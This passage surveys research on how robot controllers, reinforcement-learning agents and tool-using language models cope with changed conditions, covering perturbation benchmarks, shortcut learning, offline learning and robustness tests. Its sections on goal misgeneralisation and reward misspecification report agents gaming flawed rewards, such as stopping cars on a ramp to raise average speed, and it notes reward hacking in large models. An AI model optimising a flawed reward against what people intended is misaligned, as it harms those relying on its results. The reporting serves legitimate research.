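When a robot fails in an unfamiliar kitchen, the cause could be the light, the height of the counter or the shape of a cup, and a physical trial rarely shows which. Researchers separate these causes with perturbation benchmarks, sets of simulated tasks in which one condition changes while the task stays the same. That condition might be the camera position, the lighting, the object layout, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the noise in the images or the delay before an action takes effect. Simulated runs need few resources, so researchers can test every controller in both familiar and shifted conditions, which they did not do in most of the physical trials.

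### Matched runs

Some starting arrangements are harder than others, so the results of two sets of runs can differ by chance even if the change being tested has no effect. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by running their tests in pairs. Both runs in a pair had the same kitchen, objects, starting state, instruction and random seed for the controller, and differed only in the condition being tested.

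GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model, was tested on four long household tasks, such as washing lettuce, with 20 pairs of runs per task for each change, one run with the change and one without. One altered camera angle left the average success rate the same, but the outcome changed in 8 of the 80 pairs, four from success to failure and four from failure to success.

Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. With 80 pairs and 8 changed outcomes, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points. With two unrelated sets of 80 runs and a success rate near 70%, it would be about 7 points.

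A success rate that is already low can't fall much further, so the team kept only tasks that GR00T completed in at least 12 of 20 runs under unchanged conditions. Four of 16 tasks qualified. Two other controllers succeeded once and twice in 40 unchanged runs, and the team did not test them further. The results therefore cover only one controller, on tasks it usually completed.

### Seven changes to familiar tasks

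Most of this research uses LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The test conditions closely resemble the training data, and many controllers now succeed more than 95% of the time. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, created 10,030 variants of these tasks by changing seven conditions. Two of the ten controllers they tested were OpenVLA-OFT and π0, an earlier version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5:

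| Condition | What changes | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera | Distance, position or angle | 56.4% | 13.8% |
| Starting pose | The arm's joint angles | 31.9% | 6.0% |
| Wording | Longer or less direct instructions | 79.5% | 58.8% |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 88.7% | 85.0% |
| Background | Wall and table textures | 93.3% | 81.4% |
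| Image noise | Blur and other distortions | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Layout | Extra objects, or a target in a new place | 74.2% | 68.9% |

Changes to the camera and starting pose reduced performance the most. Both alter the relation between what the controller observes and how the arm has to move, while a new wall texture does not. An unfamiliar starting pose also puts the arm off the demonstrated path, where cloned controllers have few examples to copy.

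A camera on the arm's wrist helped when the main camera was changed. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.4% of these tasks with a wrist camera, compared with 10.4% for a version without one. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three controllers with wrist cameras still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

The fairly small loss from rewording is misleading, because a controller that ignores its instructions will also have high retention under rewording. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction at all. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Rewording tests therefore need an additional check that different instructions produce different actions.

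Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations with varied conditions. Its overall success rate was 79.5%, compared with 67.9% for a similar version trained without the varied data. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

The improvement did not carry over to *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, which uses a different set of changes. The version with the extra data averaged 59.2% there under changes made before the run and 63.8% under changes made during it, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% for the comparable version without the extra data.

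### Changes while the arm is moving

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports on 17 controllers and eight tasks. Of its 42 changes, 22 are in place before a run starts and 20 occur during it, for example when an object moves or something blocks the view. The changes during a run lowered success by an average of 26.5 points.

The results for OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and OpenVLA-OFT, the same model with improved fine-tuning, show how much the choice of measure matters:

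| Changes during the run | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar conditions | 64.6% | 97.1% |
| Success, shifted conditions | 36.4% | 64.6% |
| Points lost | 28.2 | 32.5 |
| Retention | 56% | 67% |
| Ratio of failure rates | 1.8 | 12.2 |

Under shifted conditions, OpenVLA-OFT loses more points than OpenVLA but keeps a larger share of its performance. It does as well there as OpenVLA does under familiar conditions, so it is plainly the better controller. But someone who had planned for its 2.9% failure rate under familiar conditions would see about twelve times as many failures under shifted ones.

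The timing of a change matters too. LingBot-VA was the best of the 17 under changes during a run. It succeeded 57% of the time when the object that receives the item was in a new position from the start, but 29% when that object moved during the run. Camera changes had the opposite pattern, with 6% success when the camera was different from the start and 61% when it changed partway through. Perhaps by then the arm had often finished the part of the task that depended on the main camera.

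*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven controllers under 22 changes, each at three strengths, and compared the results with unchanged runs on the same tasks and seeds. Success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%, so the controllers kept 50–65% of their original success rates. Blocking part of the camera's view lowered success the most, with an average of 33% of the original rate remaining, followed by errors in the gripper's reported position, with 39%.

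Average retention was 48% when the simulator delayed actions and 70% when it dropped some actions. Delays probably lowered retention more because a delayed action responds to an earlier state, and the controller then has to correct the result.

Some near-total failures don't show up in the averages. With motion blur, π0.5 retained 67% of its performance at the mildest strength, 36% at the middle one and 0.5% at the strongest, while TBD-VLA, another of the seven, stayed near 68% throughout. A test at a single strength could have missed this difference. Adding a distracting instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's retention to 0.4%, although the model kept about two-thirds of its performance under some other language changes.

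### Whether the best controller in familiar conditions is also the most robust

In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) compared six released controllers on the original LIBERO tasks and on tasks with six of the seven LIBERO-Plus changes, all but wording. The best and worst scores were 1.58 points apart on the original tasks and 14.62 points apart on the changed ones. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest score on the original tasks, 98.1%, but fell to 73.9% on the changed ones. π0.5 had the lowest original score, 96.5%, but the highest score on the changed tasks, 85.3%.

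The controllers again did worst when the camera or starting pose changed, with average success rates of 58% and 60%, compared with 95% when the lighting changed. They ranked in yet another order on a separate test of paraphrased instructions, with success rates from 51% to 82%.

The rank correlation between familiar and shifted scores was −0.37, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With six controllers, a correlation must reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant, and the familiar scores were so close that chance could have changed their order. Some scores are also better supported than others, because only three of the six entries met the team's standard for a faithful reproduction.

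Across a wider range of controllers, success under familiar conditions is a good predictor of success under changed ones. In the averages from *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the rank correlation between the two is about 0.93 when conditions change during a run and about 0.77 when they change before it starts. For the seven controllers in *LIBERO-MOR*, it is about 0.88. These correlations are high partly because some controllers did poorly in all conditions.

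Among the strongest controllers, scores under familiar conditions are a less reliable guide to how they will rank when conditions change. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, FastWAM, which builds on a video-prediction model, scored 97.8% under familiar conditions and 70.1% under changes during the run, while π0.5 scored 93.3% and 73.8%. A score of 60% under familiar conditions is still a good reason to reject a controller, but a difference between 96% and 98% is almost no help in predicting which will cope better with a moved camera.

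### Inferring the task from the camera view

Large robot datasets usually combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and tasks. If one laboratory always films from the left and records only drawer opening, a model can infer the task from the view and ignore the instruction. This is called shortcut learning, and it resembles the causal confusion of the car that stayed stopped because its speed was zero.

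Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings. Each part of the collection had little visual variety, and the parts hardly overlapped. In simulation, three controllers trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appeared only in another part.

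The researchers also calculated how strongly such a collection ties tasks to views. Suppose it has two equally large parts with no tasks or views in common. The view then reveals which part a recording came from, which is one bit of information about the task. Entropy measures variety in bits, and is 0 for a single option and 2 for four equally common ones. If *C* is the sum of the entropies of the tasks and of the views within each part, then

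strength of the link = 2 × shared information / (task entropy + view entropy) = 4 / (*C* + 4)

When each part has one task and one view, *C* is 0 and the link has its maximum strength of 1. When each part has four tasks and four views, *C* is 8 and the strength falls to one-third. The shortcut is then less useful, but it remains because the view still reveals which part the recording came from. Making the two parts overlap can remove the shortcut, because the same view then appears with tasks from both.

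Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0 on one object filmed from one camera and a second object filmed from another, then swapped the cameras. π0 succeeded in 20% of trials and often reached for the object that had been paired with that camera view in training. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both cameras, it succeeded in 75% of trials and no longer chose objects by camera view. Adding computer-generated images of each scene from the other camera's position instead raised success from 20% to 55%.

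More variety made the problem worse in one of their simulated tests. They increased the number of views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, and success with new combinations fell to zero. A company that records each new task at a new site could make the same mistake. Recording a new object in every new room, as recommended after the earlier room experiments, avoided this problem because each controller learned only one task.

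Another way to break the link is to change what the model learns from the images. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) first trained a separate network on pairs of clips that showed the same movement with different views, backgrounds or image quality. The network learned to give both clips in a pair the same internal description. The controller then learned to predict this description for the next moments of the task and used the prediction to choose its actions.

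In a simulated test with swapped views, an ordinary controller never succeeded, and its score for following the view instead of the instruction was 0.73 out of 1. A new method succeeded 58% of the time and scored 0.05 on the same measure.

On the four visual changes in LIBERO-Plus, the controller trained with the new method averaged 69.1%, down from 81.6% under familiar conditions, so it kept 85% of its score. A comparison controller with the same design and the same altered source images, but trained without the new method, fell from 82.0% to 38.2%, so the altered images were not enough by themselves. The more robust controller's gains come with a lower score under familiar conditions than the leading controllers have.

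### Model size and pretraining

If larger models coped better with change, retention should rise with the number of parameters. The published LIBERO-Plus results show no such pattern:

| Controller | Parameters (billions) | Familiar | Shifted | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO-VLA | 2 | 97.4% | 89.7% | 92% |
| Cosmos Policy | 2.0 | 97.6% | 80.5% | 82% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.4 | 97.9% | 75.1% | 77% |
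| π0.5 | 3.6 | 96.5% | 85.3% | 88% |
| ABot-M0 | 4 | 96.8% | 80.0% | 83% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 | 98.1% | 73.9% | 75% |
| OpenVLA | 7 | 76.5% | 15.6% | 20% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 97.1% | 69.6% | 72% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 8.9 | 97.9% | 78.8% | 80% |
| FastWAM | 12.4 | 96.6% | 70.7% | 73% |

The NEO-VLA figures come from *From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026), and the ABot-M0 figures come from *RoboSeed* (2026). The two OpenVLA rows are from the original LIBERO-Plus study. The other six rows are from the *IndustrialVLA-Bench* comparison, whose shifted average leaves out changes in wording. The counts for NEO-VLA and ABot-M0 cover only the main network.

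OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT have the same base model but retain 20% and 72%, which is the clearest evidence that something other than size matters. The other controllers differ in architecture, cameras, training data and fine-tuning all at once, so the table can't show the effect of size alone. The parameter counts also depend on what one includes. Fan and colleagues list FastWAM at 6 billion, about half the figure in the table.

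*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also found that size alone did not explain how well 12 controllers generalised. The 3-billion-parameter π0.5 scored 57% on its tasks, while none of the five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored above 25%. None of these studies ran a proper test of scale, which would train one design at several sizes on the same data and measure each version in both conditions.

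The evidence for pretraining is better, though still thin. Fan and colleagues list two versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-RobotManip, one labeled "scratch", presumably because it lacks the robot pretraining. The pretrained version scored 89.0% on LIBERO-Plus and the scratch version 78.3%. The difference was largest for new starting poses (75.5% against 44.9%) and under one point for lighting.

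A comparison of two versions of NEO-VLA tested whether a controller needs to keep its general knowledge while it learns to act. One version continued to train on image-and-text questions alongside robot actions, and the other trained on actions alone. In scenes with randomised conditions, the first succeeded 69.4% of the time and the second 10.7%. The second had also lost the ability to produce valid text. Both versions started from the same model, so this comparison is stronger evidence than a ranking of different controllers.

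In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 and ACT, a much smaller controller with no pretraining, on the same 100 demonstrations per task. Under familiar conditions, ACT did better, averaging 29% success on one-armed tasks and 45% on two-armed ones, compared with 21% and 13% for π0.5. But visual changes lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 points on both kinds of task, compared with 8 to 10 points for π0.5.

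Part of that advantage may arise only because losses are measured in percentage points and π0.5 had a lower success rate to begin with. The averages include only tasks with at least 10% success, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Changes in wording had almost no effect on ACT, probably because its actions did not depend on the instructions.

### What simulated changes leave out

In deployment, several conditions often change at once. A new room, for example, can alter the light, the background and the layout. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes did more damage than they would if their effects were independent. Xiao and colleagues tested larger combinations, chosen because they were damaging. Average retention was 16.5% with changes to the arm's starting pose and actions, 8.5% with a combination that also affected the objects and the camera image, and 2.9% with eight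 changes at once.

Training on such combinations raised π0.5's retention by 31.8 points on scenarios kept out of training, compared with 10.9 points for training on the single-change data from LIBERO-Plus. Testing only one condition at a time can reveal a controller's weak points, but multiplying the results can't predict its performance in a new building.

Researchers have rarely checked whether a drop in success rate in simulation matches the drop on real tasks. Morgan and colleagues trained ACT on five real tasks and tested it under seven conditions, with 20 trials of each combination. The simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones. The relative effects agreed better. The share of the original success rate that remained after a change differed between simulation and reality by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Some of the disagreement is probably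 chance, because a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points after 20 trials.

That check tested one controller, mostly under changes in appearance. The simulator treats objects as rigid, so it can't be used to test how a controller handles a crumpled towel, and it doesn't fully capture friction or force. The scores also count a gentle miss and a violent collision as the same failure.

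Benchmark averages don't reflect how often each change occurs in a particular workplace. Judging by its LIBERO-Plus results, OpenVLA-OFT would have a success rate of about 91% in a factory cell where only the lighting and background vary, but about 32% if the arm starts from a different pose each time. The rate would probably be lower still if people also keep moving the camera.

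## Reinforcement-learning agents in situations they were not trained on

Most of the driving and robot controllers described so far learned by copying demonstrations. Reinforcement learning exposes a controller to the results of its own mistakes, so self-induced shift is less of a problem. But the controller, usually called an agent in this field, may still be deployed in situations that differ from those it trained in. Video games are useful for studying this because software can generate as many new levels as researchers need. Training on enough levels has closed most of the gap between performance on the training levels and on new levels of the same kind. It has helped much less with changes that the training levels never included, such as a reward in a new place or an unusual opponent.

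### CoinRun: the same practice, spread over more levels

The cleanest early measurement used CoinRun, a platform game built at OpenAI. A character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on levels they had never seen.

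Every agent practised for 256 million time steps, so the amount of experience stayed the same while its variety changed. The team used two image networks, a simple one with three layers and a deeper one called IMPALA. The figures are the percentages of levels solved, averaged over five training runs:

| Training levels | Simple, training levels | Simple, new levels | Deeper, training levels | Deeper, new levels |
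|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 92.7% | 75.6% | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, the deeper network did no better on new levels than the simple one, but when trained on 4,000, it did better by more than 17 points. Its advantage evidently depended on the variety of training levels.

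The simple network's gap shrank from 33 points to 2, but about a third of that reduction came from doing worse on the training levels. With 500 levels, which network has the larger gap depends on the measure. The simple network lost more points on new levels (27, against 19 for the deeper network), but failures became about 24 times as common for the deeper network and 14 times as common for the simple one.

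The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize depends on the game. In a maze game, the deeper network with an added memory solved 99% of its training mazes and 87% of new ones after training on 16,000 mazes. It needed 64,000 to narrow the gap to one percentage point. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 as the number of levels rose from 100 to 1,600, then climbed to 15.2 with 409,600. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set teach skills that help with the harder ones.

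Standard ways of discouraging memorisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network, helped agents handle situations they were not trained on. Adding randomness to the agent's actions during training helped more. Random actions probably take the agent off its usual path, much as noise does to a human demonstrator.

### Procgen, and what later work changed

CoinRun became the first of 16 games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and on new ones took as many as 10,000 training levels. In another experiment, agents trained on the same levels in the same order every time. They became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in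 random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The team also compared three widths of the IMPALA network, the widest with about 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest. Wider networks learned faster and, after training on 500 levels, did better on new ones. This is better evidence for the effect of model size than the ranking of robot controllers by parameter count, because all three networks had the same design and training levels.

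New levels in these tests come from the same generator as the training levels, so the gap measures how well an agent generalizes from a sample of that generator's levels, not how it would cope with a change to the generator.

Later researchers improved the scores without adding training levels. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, started from VSOP, an algorithm designed to explore more. They gave it the last 8 images of the game instead of one, and added layers that process the images as a sequence. A larger version used 16 images and twice the width. With 200 training levels, the average shortfall from a perfect score on new levels fell from 0.58 to 0.36. Because the larger version changed both the number of images and the width, the effect of width alone is unclear.

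The 8-image design did not help PPO, the standard algorithm on this benchmark, and made it worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO doesn't collect enough new information for a bigger network to use. This problem is particular to reinforcement learning, where the agent's behaviour determines its training data. If the agent keeps repeating the same moves, a larger network may only memorise them better.

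Image resolution also matters. Procgen images are normally 64 × 64 pixels, which can blur a distant enemy into the background. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) rendered the games at up to 112 × 112 pixels. The standard IMPALA network gained little, and they suspect this is because all its extra parameters go into one layer. The network divides the image into a grid and gives each cell its own weights in the next layer, so going from an 8 × 8 grid to 14 × 14 triples the size of that layer.

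A version of the network that averages over the grid has the same number of parameters at any resolution. Its best score on new levels was 0.674, compared with 0.527 for the standard network, on a scale where 1 is optimal. As images grew from 48 to 112 pixels, the gap between its scores on training and new levels narrowed from about 0.30 to 0.23. The largest gains came in games with small or distant objects, so some of the apparent failure to generalise was due to poor perception.

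A gap can also be hard to interpret without knowing how well random play would do. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, provides this baseline for eight games. The results for Heist, in which the agent has to collect keys and reach a gem, show why it matters:

| Heist | Training levels | New levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| Agent after 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
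| Agent after 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The agent with more training did much better on familiar levels but still no better than chance on new ones. Retention fell from 65% to 43% with more training, even though the less-trained agent had no skill on new levels to lose. The longer runs also used more parallel copies of the game, so training length may not be the only cause.

The way an agent picks its actions can also change the result. In Miner, an agent scored 5.93 on new levels when it drew its actions at random from the probabilities it had learned, but only 0.60 when it always took the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that always taking the most probable action can leave the agent stuck repeating a failing move, while a little randomness eventually gets it out.

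### The agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun always puts the coin at the right-hand end of a level, no matter how many levels it generates, so an agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to seek the coin or just to move right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

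The researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent's skills carry over to new conditions, but it acts as if it were maximising a different reward from the one used in training. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They worry that a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal could do far more damage than one that has stopped working.

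To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that it came from something pursuing a goal, and the other is that it came from an arbitrary rule for choosing moves. An agent has misgeneralised its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

*P*(τ | pursuing some goal) > *P*(τ | arbitrary rule)

In a small grid world, one agent went efficiently to where the goal had been during training. The calculated probability that it was pursuing a goal was over 99.9%. The probability was 7% for an agent that wandered after starting from an unfamiliar square. The calculation requires a list of possible goals and how likely each is, so it is impractical in complicated environments.

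A success rate alone can hide the problem, because an agent running to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple script that moved right with random jumps got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the agent's skill at staying alive.

The 100,000 training levels were far more than agents had needed to handle ordinary new levels, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly improved behaviour, and that more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in it.

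So few exceptions were probably enough because an agent that has mastered the ordinary levels still loses reward on the unusual ones, which therefore provide much of its remaining training signal. In behaviour cloning, the error is averaged over all frames, and the frame in which a waiting car finally pulls away is only one of hundreds.

Small exceptions in training helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, agents went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When training instead varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. An engineer therefore can't assume that a fixed share of exceptions, such as 2%, will be enough.

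It can also be hard to tell what an agent has learned instead of the intended goal. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so the researchers made it possible to walk through the wall. Agents reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. It had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

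Robot training also has to vary the things that are expected to change in deployment. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared training on up to 16 scenes of one object with training on up to 8 objects in one scene each. One of its methods did worse than the original controller on unfamiliar objects after training with one or four objects, and did better only after training with eight.

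### A flawed reward does harm without any shift

In CoinRun the reward was correct, and the agent failed because conditions changed. An agent can also fail in the conditions it trained on if the reward leaves out something people care about. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by training agents on a flawed reward and scoring them on the true one. They built nine such rewards across four simulated problems: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the problem.

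In one traffic problem, the true aim is to shorten journeys, but the agent's reward is the average speed of all the cars. The agent controls cars joining a highway from a ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is about to join. If it merges and everyone travels at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stops on the ramp and the others speed up to 28, the average rises to 26.6, but the stopped car never completes its journey. Larger networks learned to stop cars on the ramp, whereas smaller ones learned to merge.

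With five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those cases the fall was sudden, so extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it. Changes other than network size also lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training raised it at first and then lowered it. In a traffic problem, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same.

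In the other four cases, greater capability did not cause this harm. For example, one agent was rewarded for keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible, though the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints. A more capable agent is a problem only when the flawed reward and the true reward require different behaviour.

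An agent that exploits a flawed reward would not show a gap between training and deployment, because it does the same thing in both and its measured reward stays high. The problem still resembles self-induced shift. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a flawed reward can track real quality early in training, until optimisation leads the model to unusual outputs where reward and quality no longer match. This can happen without any change in the environment, and training on more varied levels would not correct the reward.

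### Learning from a fixed log

Learning by trial and error can be expensive or dangerous outside a game. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed log of earlier actions and rewards. The aim is usually to do better than whoever produced the log, so the agent has to choose some actions that they didn't.

Many methods learn a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward expected after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well from then on. Training moves each estimate towards

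*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the recorded reward, *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over every action *a*′ available there, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The trouble comes from the maximum, because it includes actions that the log never shows in that state.

Suppose the log shows one action in *s*′, worth 10, and ten other actions are each worth 8. If the network's estimates for those ten have errors that average zero with a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will be about 12.6 on average. The agent then prefers an action that is worse than the recorded one, and training copies the inflated value back to earlier states. Trying the action would return 8 and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot try it, and more recordings of the logged action do not correct the error.

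When an agent learns from logged data, its overestimates of action values can accumulate. If each update adds an excess of 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total excess can grow to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Many algorithms therefore penalise the agent for departing from the logged actions. This limits the errors but makes the method more like behaviour cloning.

*An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that ordinary algorithms could learn Atari games well from logs alone, and attributed earlier failures partly to smaller and less diverse datasets. *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines diversity more precisely by how well the errors in an agent's value estimates for the logged states and actions predict its errors for those a new policy would produce. By this standard, a huge log could be diverse enough to evaluate one policy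 and nearly useless for evaluating another.

Ishita Mediratta and colleagues directly tested the effect of variety in training data in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using logs from Procgen and a simulated shopping website. For every method they tried, adding variety to the log improved performance in new situations, while adding more data of the same kind did not. Agents that trained by playing the games did better on new levels than any that learned from logs. Among the methods that used logs, behaviour cloning beat the more elaborate offline algorithms when the log covered many levels and the test used new ones.

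In 2024, Seohong Park and colleagues found that turning value estimates into actions was often a bigger bottleneck for offline agents than the estimates themselves. They compared the agents' action errors in states like those in the logged data with their errors in the states they reached when they ran. Many agents already chose well in the logged states but were limited by their choices in the unfamiliar states they reached at test time. Further practice in the environment helped mostly by improving those choices. Behaviour cloning has the same self-induced shift, and the lower bounds for cloned controllers also cover offline learning.

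In 2025 Park and colleagues tested whether far more data would be enough for agents to master long, difficult simulated tasks. They used logs of up to a billion steps, as much as 1,000 times larger than usual, but several standard algorithms levelled off well below full performance. They traced this mainly to the tasks' long horizon. When a reward comes 1,000 steps after an action, ordinary updates pass its value back through a chain of 1,000 estimates, and each can add an error.

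One remedy is to add up several recorded rewards before relying on an estimate. In a 1,000-step task, adding 50 rewards at a time reduces the chain of estimates from 1,000 links to 20. Methods that shortened the horizon in this way, or by splitting a task into nearer goals, made much better use of the large logs. Without these changes, the algorithms could not turn more data into better long-range estimates.

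Agents also still struggle with changes in the physics. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) trained agents on logs from several versions of simulated walking bodies. When the body changed beyond the range in the logs, these agents lost more performance than earlier agents trained online. The paper lists this as an open problem.

### Opponents that look for the gap

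In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment and can deliberately create situations the agent has never met. The best-known example comes from Go, where the strongest programs learn by playing against themselves. As a result, even after an enormous number of games, they have mostly met positions that arise when similar programs play well.

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far better than any human player, though amateurs could beat the adversary. It beat KataGo by reaching a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudged, in which KataGo's stones form a ring that the adversary slowly surrounds and captures.

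The attack also worked against other leading programs that the adversary had never trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and used it to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play. Letting KataGo look further ahead made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

Two years later Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the attack, another trained in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and a program with a different type of neural network. Some of these resisted the original attack, but training on examples of it had not removed the underlying weakness, and newly trained adversaries beat all three in most games, usually with a new form of the ring.

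An opponent who knows where a program fails is a much harsher test than a random change of conditions. A program that almost never loses in ordinary play can still lose nearly every game to such an opponent. The average success rate is a poor measure of that risk, even over many test games.

Training against a worst case can work better when the possible changes are few and engineers can list them. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, did this for nine simulated control tasks. For a cart balancing a pole, for example, they chose three pole lengths. At each update, the software calculated where the cart and pole would go next with each length, and used the lowest of the resulting values:

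*r* + γ min *Q*(*s*′ₚ, *a*′), over the three versions *p*

The agents then had to balance poles of lengths that were not among the three. They did better than agents trained in the ordinary way, as did agents that used the average of the three values instead of the lowest. Many more samples, and more varied ones, did not bring the ordinary agents up to the same level, so variety in the data helped less than a training target that took it into account. The method depends on knowing in advance that the pole's length is what may change.

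### Agents that call software tools

Language models that call software tools, such as a search service or a booking system, face a similar problem. Developers usually train and test them with clear requests and working tools, but in deployment users make typing errors and services time out. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 199 tasks with 22 kinds of change, each based on a documented failure.

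The changes fall into four groups. Changes to what the model reads, such as typing errors or rewording, lowered every model's accuracy by less than 5 points. Adding tools with confusing names usually lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Misleading information about a tool's cost or speed, which the researchers classify as a change to the reward, lowered it by about 40. Tool errors, which change the transition from one state to the next, lowered it by about 30. In the tool-error tests, the model's first call always returned an error such as a timeout, and its score depended on what it did next.

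Three families of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters show how the losses changed with size:

| Model | Accuracy, no changes | Points lost, misleading information | Points lost, tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoopTool 8B | 71.4% | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| LoopTool 32B | 77.9% | 50.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3% | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.9% | 46.4 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75.4% | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| MUA-RL 8B | 67.8% | 40.1 | 22.9 |
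| MUA-RL 14B | 62.8% | 33.4 | 20.2 |
| MUA-RL 32B | 68.3% | 39.7 | 21.8 |

The largest model in each family was the most accurate under normal conditions, but larger models mostly lost as much accuracy as smaller ones, or more, when conditions changed. After a tool error, the largest LoopTool and Qwen3 models did no better than the smallest. LoopTool succeeded 38% of the time with 32 billion parameters and 42% with 8 billion. Qwen3 succeeded about 38% of the time with either 8 or 32 billion parameters, and 50% with 14 billion.

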